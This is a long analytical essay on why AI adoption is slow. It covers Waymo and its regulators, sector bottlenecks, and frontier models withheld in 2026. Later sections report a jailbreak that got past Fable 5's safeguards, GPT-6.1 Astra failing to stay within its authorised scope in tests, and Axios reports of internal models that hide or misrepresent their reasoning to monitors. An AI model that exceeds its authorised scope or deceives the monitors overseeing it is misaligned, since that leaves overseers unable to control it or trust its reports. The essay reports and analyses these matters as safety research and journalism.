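The total number of crashes is a much worse guide. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California up to 19 November, but Waymo also does most of the state's driverless driving. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that Waymo's collision rate in the state, which counts any contact however slight, fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in seven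 quarters.

The evidence that Waymo causes fewer injuries on city streets is therefore good. It is much weaker for freeways, where Waymo began carrying the public only in late 2025.

### Cars, maps and depots

To double its service, Waymo has to buy and maintain thousands more cars, whereas a software company can just copy its product. Waymo's 4,000 cars provide 500,000 rides a week, or about 18 per car per day. Sacra, which sells data to investors, estimated Waymo's annualized revenue in February at $355 million, or roughly $17 a ride. At a hypothetical price of $150,000 including sensors, a car that lasts five years would cost about $4.60 a ride, before charging, cleaning, insurance and staff.

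The purchase price is probably not the main limit. Investors gave Waymo $16 billion in February 2026, enough to buy more than 100,000 cars at that price. Running them profitably is harder. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's share of the loss.

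Each new city also needs detailed maps and depots where the cars charge and staff clean them. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides within months, but progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for driverless taxis. The cars have to drive between depots and customers, and in California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have grown faster than demand. Staff helped cars remotely about four times per 100 rides.

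Even after this growth, the effect on road safety is tiny. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and Waymo drives roughly one in 10,000 of them. Human drivers would kill about three people a year over that distance, so even perfect cars would save only that many.

### Who gives permission

American states license drivers, and the federal government sets standards for vehicles. A car without a driver therefore needs to satisfy both.

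To sell driverless rides in California, a company needs approval from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars are safe enough for the road and issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and deployment. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials objected that the cars got in the way of fire engines. Three years later the commission approved Waymo for 18 counties. Cities can object to these decisions but cannot veto them. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state in July 2026 for new rules on large events after stranded Waymos probably worsened traffic jams on 4 July, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways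 Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

Some other states require much less. Texas barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars in 2017 and let companies run them without a driver if they met basic conditions such as insurance. A 2025 law added a state authorisation, but it relies heavily on the company's own statements. But New York and Washington, D.C., still required a person at the wheel in early 2026, regardless of the car's safety record.

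Federal standards matter most for cars without ordinary controls. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against these standards, many of which assume a human driver who uses pedals and mirrors. Waymo has mostly avoided the problem by adding sensors and computers to cars that still have a steering wheel. A company that removes the controls may need an exemption, which has traditionally covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year. The federal regulator can also investigate or order a recall after cars are on the road. It opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

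### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, less than 11 weeks after the commission's vote. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown officials only the part of the video before the dragging. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to play the whole video in meetings with regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors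 that it had filed a false report.

Cruise never sold driverless rides again. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a year later, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Because the DMV gave both reasons, it is unclear whether the crash alone would have ended Cruise's permits. Waymo kept its permits after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in early 2026. This suggests that disclosure matters, though the child's injuries were far less serious than those in the Cruise crash.

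### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July 2026 after a software update. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from all California freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states too.

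According to Waymo, nobody was hurt in the construction zone and no car hit anything. The incident wouldn't appear in a comparison of injuries or crashes, but it put road workers at risk. They hadn't agreed to take part in a test of driverless cars, though passengers arguably do, and a later correction can't undo a death. When a human driver makes the same mistake, the state can take away that person's licence, but regulators have a reason to restrict Waymo's whole fleet. The cars share their software, so a fault in one suggests the others may have it too.

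If Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban will cause some injuries by sending passengers back to human drivers. But the safety comparisons cover mostly city streets, and Waymo's first round of fixes hadn't worked. The restriction was also much narrower than the one the DMV had imposed on Cruise, because it let Waymo's city service continue.

To regain permission, Waymo has to show that its cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles. It can still test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel, but when the specialist takes over, engineers have to work out what the car would have done alone.

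## Why sectors differ, and whether better AI shortens the delays

Programmers can let AI act alone without permission from an outside authority, but doctors, lawyers and taxi companies can't. The answers to the five questions below explain much of the difference. They apply to AI that acts alone, since doctors and lawyers may already use it as an assistant.

| | Software | Medicine | Law | Driving |
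|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do errors come to light? | Automated tests find many within minutes | Patients get worse, sometimes years later | A judge or opponent finds them, or the client loses | Crashes are obvious, but rare faults take millions of miles to appear |
| Can anyone undo them? | Usually, but not a data leak | Often not | Lawyers can correct a filing, but not always a lost case | Not an injury or a death |
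| Who is liable? | The software company, within limits set by contract | The doctor or hospital, but unclear if no doctor was involved | The lawyer who signs, but unclear for a chatbot | Mainly the company that runs the cars |
| Who must approve? | The employer | The FDA, state legislators and whoever pays for care | State courts and legislators | State agencies, plus federal regulators for unusual vehicles |
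| What must people reorganise? | Review, testing and planning | Referrals, record-keeping and billing | Checking and hourly billing | Little for passengers, but the company needs cars, maps and depots |

Adoption also varies by task within a field. A doctor who dictates notes to an AI can correct a mistake on the spot. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but that figure includes transcription. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

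The first four questions have the easiest answers for software, yet AI has increased the amount of code programmers write much more than the number of releases they ship. A lack of regulation is therefore not enough to produce a large gain. The answers are much harder for driving, but Waymo grew quickly once it had permission and working cars. Passengers order a Waymo much as they order any taxi, so they had almost nothing to reorganise. Once people allow it, AI that takes over a whole job may spread faster than AI that takes over one step.

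### Usage by industry

How widely an industry uses AI seems to depend more on how much of its work happens on computers than on how strictly it is regulated. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) finds much higher adoption in information technology, professional services and large firms than in construction, wholesale trade and small businesses. Adoption is low in construction even though a builder needs no permission to write a quote with a chatbot. Licensing rules mainly limit what AI may do on its own, and law firms use it widely despite having many rules to follow.

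The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) states that 40% of American employees use AI at work, twice the share in 2023. Spending better indicates how deeply they use it. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Anthropic's prospectus that enterprise Claude users doing work other than coding spend less than $75 a month on average. The software company that set out to double its output was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, more than 11 times as much. That company put no limit on AI spending, so the difference at a typical firm is probably smaller. A coding agent can also use far more computing power than a question about a contract, even if the answer about the contract is worth more.

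Anthropic's list of large customers can also make use look deeper than it is. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, and that they include over half of the Fortune 500. But $100,000 a year pays for about 110 people at $75 a month, or ten developers at $856. A company with 50,000 employees could pass that threshold even if nearly all of them used another company's AI or none at all. Anthropic's five largest customers, by contrast, provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some of them may build Claude into products for other firms, in which case use is less concentrated than spending.

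### Narayanan and Kapoor: a speed limit at every stage

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. They use "normal" to mean that people can treat AI as a tool under human control and expect it to spread as earlier powerful technologies did. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

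Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which AI reaches the economy into three stages. *Invention* produces new methods and models, such as a better language model. *Innovation* turns a model into a product, such as a tool that searches case law. In *diffusion*, the product spreads through society, as lawyers learn to use the tool and their firms change how they staff and bill cases. They later split diffusion in two, because individuals learn slowly but fairly predictably, while changes to organisations and laws often need many people to agree. For example, air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

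Different things limit the speed of each stage. Innovation is slow when developers can learn only from real use. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo, which had to test each step of its development on real roads, with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If so, slow adoption would also slow the improvement of AI products.

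Diffusion is slow partly because a product that works in tests may fail in use. Hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which Narayanan and Kapoor have studied, often failed in practice, according to Prospect. AI also tends to speed up work that earlier software had already made faster, so the step it improves is seldom the bottleneck. In law, faster work may not help clients. If both sides use AI to produce more documents, each has more to answer and neither gains an advantage. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) adds that licensing rules may keep consumers from using what AI can already do.

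Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that their forecast doesn't assume models will stop improving, so they don't count a disappointing model as support for it or a breakthrough as a refutation. They also object to treating access as adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

That example also shows a weakness in their case. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that automatically chose when to use a thinking model, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that use of thinking models rose dramatically. OpenAI had removed the need for users to learn a new skill, so at least some delays at the user's end can disappear in a single product update.

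Their position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI is repeatedly used to build better AI, has also shifted. In 2025 they held that their argument would survive it because many limits on AI lie outside the technology, though a footnote conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. Narayanan's July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity such as through recursive self-improvement". This is a large exception. Scott Alexander, one of the writers of the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, considers self-improvement the main point of disagreement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI help with writing code, though with substantial uncertainty. Even a much better model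 would need permission to prescribe drugs.

The claim that AI affects the world only when someone uses it is hard to dispute, and Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis very weak. The claim that AI's impact will take decades is much stronger, because it also requires that AI can't greatly shorten the slowest stages.

### Cowen's bottlenecks

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, also expects a gradual change, and says his view doesn't rest on pessimism about the models. He begins with *cost disease*, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up more and more of the economy. Suppose people spend $50 on services that AI can provide and $50 on services that it can't, and always buy the same amounts:

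| | AI can provide | AI can't provide | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| AI makes its part ten times cheaper | $5 | $50 | $55 |
| AI makes it ten times cheaper again | $0.50 | $50 | $50.50 |

The first tenfold improvement saves 45% of the total and the second only 8%, because by then little spending is left for AI to reduce. The effect would be weaker in practice because people would buy more of what became cheap. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes a related argument from Acemoglu and colleagues that a sector with little innovation also holds back the sectors that depend on it.

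Cowen expects the same inside each industry. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks ten times as many good ideas for drugs would add little while approval stays slow. He also points to slow adopters, energy shortages and employees who hate AI.

His most interesting argument uses the *O-ring model*, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In some kinds of work the weakest contributor determines the result, and Cowen thinks that will soon be the human. In a common version of the model, a project succeeds only if every step does. Suppose AI does nine steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and a person does the tenth with an 80% chance. The project succeeds with probability

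0.99⁹ × 0.80 ≈ 0.73

If AI did its nine steps perfectly, the probability of success would rise only to 0.80 because a person would still do the tenth, so most of the extra intelligence would be wasted. If AI also did the tenth step, with 99% reliability on every step, the probability would rise to about 0.90. Cowen's argument is therefore strong while AI has to work with people, but much weaker once it can work without them.

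Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. If growth would otherwise be 2%, output after 30 years would be about 16% higher than without AI.

### AI as a remote employee

The case for rapid adoption assumes AI systems that can adapt to an organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job. Sarma and colleagues trace this idea to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who imagined such systems in 2024. A firm can take on a remote employee without redesigning itself, by providing an account, some documents and a manager. An AI that could join in the same way would avoid most of the reorganisation, such as rebuilding factories around electric motors, that delayed the gains from electricity and computers.

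Such an AI could also connect itself to a firm's existing software, either by writing code that links two databases or by using old programs through the screen as a person does. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, released as a research preview in January 2026, already reads files and works across applications. According to the prospectus, people adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same point. Once one AI had learned a firm's procedures, the firm could run a hundred copies of it without training each one, as it would have to do with new employees.

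Firms that refuse to change might not hold the economy back for long, because new ones could replace them. Bookkeeping needs no licence in the United States, so someone could start a firm with five people and hundreds of AI agents. If such firms began with 1% of the market and doubled their share every year, they would have 32% after five years, even if no established firm adopted AI. In law and medicine, new firms would face the same licensing rules as established ones.

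Narayanan doubts that AI can replace whole employees so neatly. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, and he expects people to do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to describe. For example, a bookkeeper may know that one client always forgets to send invoices in December and needs a call. An AI that learned on the job might pick this up too, so the disagreement is partly about how much AI can learn that way.

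There are also practical reasons to doubt that better AI will shorten the delays. In 2025 OpenAI was sending engineers to help customers such as John Deere put its models to use, which would have been unnecessary if models could already solve their own deployment problems. And in software, where a new firm needs no licence, the surge in new apps has not increased total downloads.

### Which delays better AI can shorten

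The remote-employee argument works for some delays and not for others:

| Delay | What better AI can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable output | Make fewer mistakes and catch more of them | Show in advance that it will be reliable in a new setting |
| Integration | Write the connecting code | Grant itself access to private data |
| Training | Understand vague instructions and explain itself | Decide what a firm should delegate |
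| Reorganisation | Draft the plan and fit existing jobs | Settle who loses power or work |
| Liability | Cause less harm, which makes insurance cheaper | Decide who pays when harm occurs |
| Consent | Provide better evidence for regulators and patients | Give permission on their behalf |
| Politics | Make a ban more costly | Settle conflicts between voters, professions and companies |
| Physical trials | Choose better designs and simulate some tests | Make a five-year follow-up take less than five years |

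Kapoor and Narayanan report in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that agents' measured reliability has improved, but much more slowly than their average accuracy. Agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. If an agent always fails at the same tenth of its tasks, a firm can give those tasks to people and the rest to the agent. If an agent fails unpredictably one time in ten, someone has to check everything it does.

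Better AI can also shorten physical trials, but it can't eliminate them. The estimate that Waymo's fleet would need 35 years to show an advantage over human drivers assumed a death rate only 20% lower. If the rate were 80% lower, 630 million miles would very probably be enough, which the fleet would drive in about two years. Even if the cars never killed anyone, the fleet would need almost a year to show an advantage.

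Delays caused by the need for permission don't shrink steadily as AI improves. Better advice would not have changed the ruling against Upsolve, for example. But a legislature can remove such a delay with one vote, as Texas did for driverless cars in 2017. More capable AI may make such a vote harder to win, since people who fear losing their jobs have a reason to oppose it. Narayanan warned in his keynote of a stronger political backlash if researchers simply let AI take over much of their own work.

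The result may be that better AI makes sectors less alike. Take an advertising agency and a hospital, and suppose that each delay starts only after the previous one ends:

| | Advertising agency | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, integration and training | 30 months | 30 months |
| Trials, approval and payment rules | 0 | 36 months |
| Total | 30 months | 66 months |
| Total if AI makes the first row three times shorter | 10 months | 46 months |

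These numbers are hypothetical. Better AI makes both the hospital and the agency faster, but the hospital goes from taking about twice as long as the agency to almost five times as long. The hospital could save time by preparing its trials and its software at the same time, but it would still need at least 36 months.

### The forecasts against the record of 2025 and 2026

The economic record so far fits the gradual view. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the world in 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". In May 2026 they cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who had observed that economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Executives in the revised NBER survey reported 0.2 points and expect 0.6, and Cowen's guess of half a point a year is between the two.

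Software is a harder test of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption, because the sector faces fewer outside limits. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. He says these companies release software only moderately faster, and that it is unclear whether users are better off. This fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that gains shrink before they reach users. Narayanan's account also means that the coding part of the job changed within a year or two, which is fast compared with the adoption of electricity.

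The market for AI has grown faster than we would expect if adoption were slow. Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. But rapid growth from a small base is common early in a technology's spread, and most non-coding users still spend little. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he still expected the transformation to take decades.

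The remote-employee argument could still be right, because it is about AI that doesn't exist yet. In October, OpenAI's own agents failed more often than any firm would tolerate in an employee. The argument can be tested once agents can do most office work reliably. If it is right, the amount of work that non-coders hand to AI should then rise severalfold within a year or two, even at firms that haven't reorganised. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a much slower rise. Counts of completed tasks would test this better than spending. Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5.5 alone cut customers' costs per task by about 40%, so a user who still pays $75 a month may already be getting much more done.

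## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: models held back by developers and governments

Slow adopters of AI can usually buy the models they aren't using. But in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all kept powerful models from people who wanted them, in most cases because the models were too good at breaking into computer systems.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Early signs during training had worried the company enough that it first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, which it had never done before. Tests then showed that the model could discover *zero-day vulnerabilities*, flaws that a program's own makers don't know about, in major operating systems and web browsers, and could exploit them without human help. This ability can help defenders fix flaws but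 also help attackers break in. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model but declined to release it to the public, largely because of this ability, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz considers Mythos the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that the public couldn't use at all when it was announced. OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2 because nobody knew what effect fluent machine-written text would have. Anthropic had a more specific concern, since Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities.

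Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Other companies couldn't buy access. The participants paid $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic.

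By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the bottleneck had moved to checking, reporting and fixing them. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It said a general release would need strong safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built.

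One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to Glasswing partners as an upgrade and described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Fable 5 has stricter *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

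| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get Mythos Preview | −42 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces it and gives access to about 50 organisations | 0 |
| 2 June | Anthropic invites about 150 more | 56 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on public sale | 63 |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 66 |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations have Mythos 5 again | 80 |
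| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 85 |

Comparable ability reached the public 63 days after the announcement and 105 days after Anthropic's staff got it. If time horizons double every four months, a 63-day delay leaves the public behind by a factor of about 1.4, and a 105-day delay by about 1.8.

The people most affected by the classifiers waited much longer. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, so biologists gained little. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that in November, more than seven months after the first announcement, the company still reserved the full model for vetted security and life-science organisations, though more of them could now apply.

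Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests. Suppose one session in 10,000 is a real attack, and the classifiers stop it but interrupt 5% of all sessions. In 10,000 sessions, they would interrupt 500, of which 499 would be harmless.

### The order that switched off Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The order didn't apply to Americans, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends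 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

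If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in reaching that conclusion. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

To regain permission, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming more often. It also promised the government computing power for testing and earlier access to future models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome "a fragile truce". The public could use a model of this strength for about three of the 85 days between the announcement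 of Mythos Preview and the return of Fable 5.

For at least two weeks, the order also cut off the Glasswing partners, who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a transparent process set out in law. There was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low for the ability it unlocks.

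### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

OpenAI put similar restrictions on GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
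- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another assessment, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

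OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for better monitoring and containment.

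On 3 September OpenAI began releasing Astra broadly, but it limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, with approved defenders to get access later. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to jailbreak it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker who tried 20 different jailbreaks, each with an 8.5% chance of working, would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers and monitors accounts. These checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

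OpenAI had planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved the release at the end of September because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Vetting customers can limit misuse, but it doesn't help if the model goes beyond what a trustworthy customer asked for. Only four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope far more often than Sol, so progress on this problem in one model evidently doesn't guarantee progress in the next. The evidence is thinner here than for GPT-6 Astra, because Reuters was relaying a Wall Street Journal report, whereas OpenAI itself described its decisions about GPT-6 Astra.

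### What employees told Axios

In the November Axios article *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some people inside and outside the companies want future frontier models to stay internal, and others want to stop training new ones. Some insiders think the problems are fixable.

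Axios bases these claims on more than two dozen unnamed sources. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios doesn't name the employees who fear that executives will put profit before safety. That is a large number of sources for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and Axios doesn't show what share of them agree. Alarmed employees are also more likely than others to talk to a journalist.

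Public evidence supports parts of the account. Mills points out that both companies have shown mathematical results from unreleased models. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for more than 150 years, and OpenAI's model helped with hundreds of other proofs. Axios's sources describe internal models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for human monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a milder form of this in Astra, which is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. But Astra evaded them mainly when researchers instructed it to, so the tests don't show that it would try on its own.

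OpenAI's spokesperson answered that its models may now come out more slowly because of new safety rules. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even when that hurts its own interests, as it did when it delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security. In the quotes Axios published, neither company denied having much stronger models or said that its employees weren't worried.

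One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and offer limited access through products for business, science or mathematics. Business Today's *Stop training new models* adds that researchers see risks even in internal testing and use.

### Wanting a model and not getting it

Training staff or reorganising work can help a firm that is slow to adopt AI, but not one that isn't allowed to use the model. The simplest way to tell the two problems apart is to open access and see how fast use rises. A jump means permission was the obstacle, and a slow rise means something else was.

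By that test, lack of permission was holding back the organisations that joined Project Glasswing. Anthropic says they were all using Mythos Preview on a large scale within weeks. They may not be typical, since Anthropic chose them for their security work and paid for much of their use. The shutdown of Fable 5 gives weaker evidence about ordinary customers. Jan Karstens, the chief technology officer of a software company, said in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) that teams that had planned for losing a model barely noticed, while "everyone else had to scramble". If he is right, some firms had come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it had been on sale.

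Adoption surveys can't detect this kind of gap. A company that wanted Mythos Preview in May and used Opus instead would have counted as an adopter of AI. METR's tracker, meanwhile, included Mythos Preview a month before the public could use a model that capable.

### Four motives for holding a model back

Fear of misuse, a *security* motive, best explains Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic let its partners use the model only for cybersecurity, released most of the model's other abilities once it believed it could block hacking requests, and still reserves the full version for vetted organisations. The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start, because Anthropic never expected to keep such abilities from attackers permanently. In June it predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to 12 months.

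Security was also the government's stated reason for its order against Fable 5, but the public evidence for that reason is weak. Export controls also don't fit the danger well, because a jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. The government may have used them simply because they were the quickest legal tool it had.

*Safety*, meaning what a model might do without a malicious user, had much less to do with the Mythos decision. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, the one that behaved most as intended, although its rare misbehaviour could be very concerning. The company judged catastrophic risks to be low and said its safety policy hadn't required it to withhold the model. It was also using Mythos Preview heavily in its own work, which would have made little sense if it mainly feared the model itself. Safety does explain the shelving of GPT-6.1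 Astra, if the report is accurate. It also partly explains GPT-6 Astra's delay, since OpenAI wanted protection against unauthorised actions by the model as well as against misuse.

A *compute shortage* affected how much people could use Fable 5 more than whether they could use it at all. Anthropic planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for each use until it had enough capacity. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use it only for the first week, for up to half of their weekly allowance. A shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to cybersecurity, because Anthropic could have rationed the model by price. But the shortage may have affected the timing of the public release. Fable 5 cost 60% less per token than Mythos Preview, which suggests that the earlier model was more expensive to run, though prices don't always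 follow costs.

*Commercial advantage* can be a reason to hold a model back or to release it. A developer that withholds a model gives up sales, but it can protect its lead and use the model to build the next one. Anthropic says it blocks copying of Fable 5 because copies without safeguards would be dangerous, but the block also protects it from competitors. Amazon and Google, which handled nearly half of Anthropic's sales in 2025, were among the first Glasswing partners. They also run much of the world's computing infrastructure, which would have been a good reason to include them anyway.

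There is better evidence of commercial pressure to release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic began selling a public version, Fable 5, less than three months after it had considered all existing safeguards insufficient. On 2 June the company said it had yet to develop the safeguards, and on 9 June it called them robust enough. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch, and more than 1,000 hours of testing in a public bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 even though Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards such a jailbreak in a brief test.

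## AI laboratories' use of their own models: does it remove the gap?

Anthropic's staff worked with Claude Mythos Preview for 105 days before the public could buy a comparable model. While customers can't use a model, the company that made it may still be using it, perhaps in part to help build its successor. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that proposals to hold new models back for longer safety tests don't slow the growth of capability, because the laboratories keep building.

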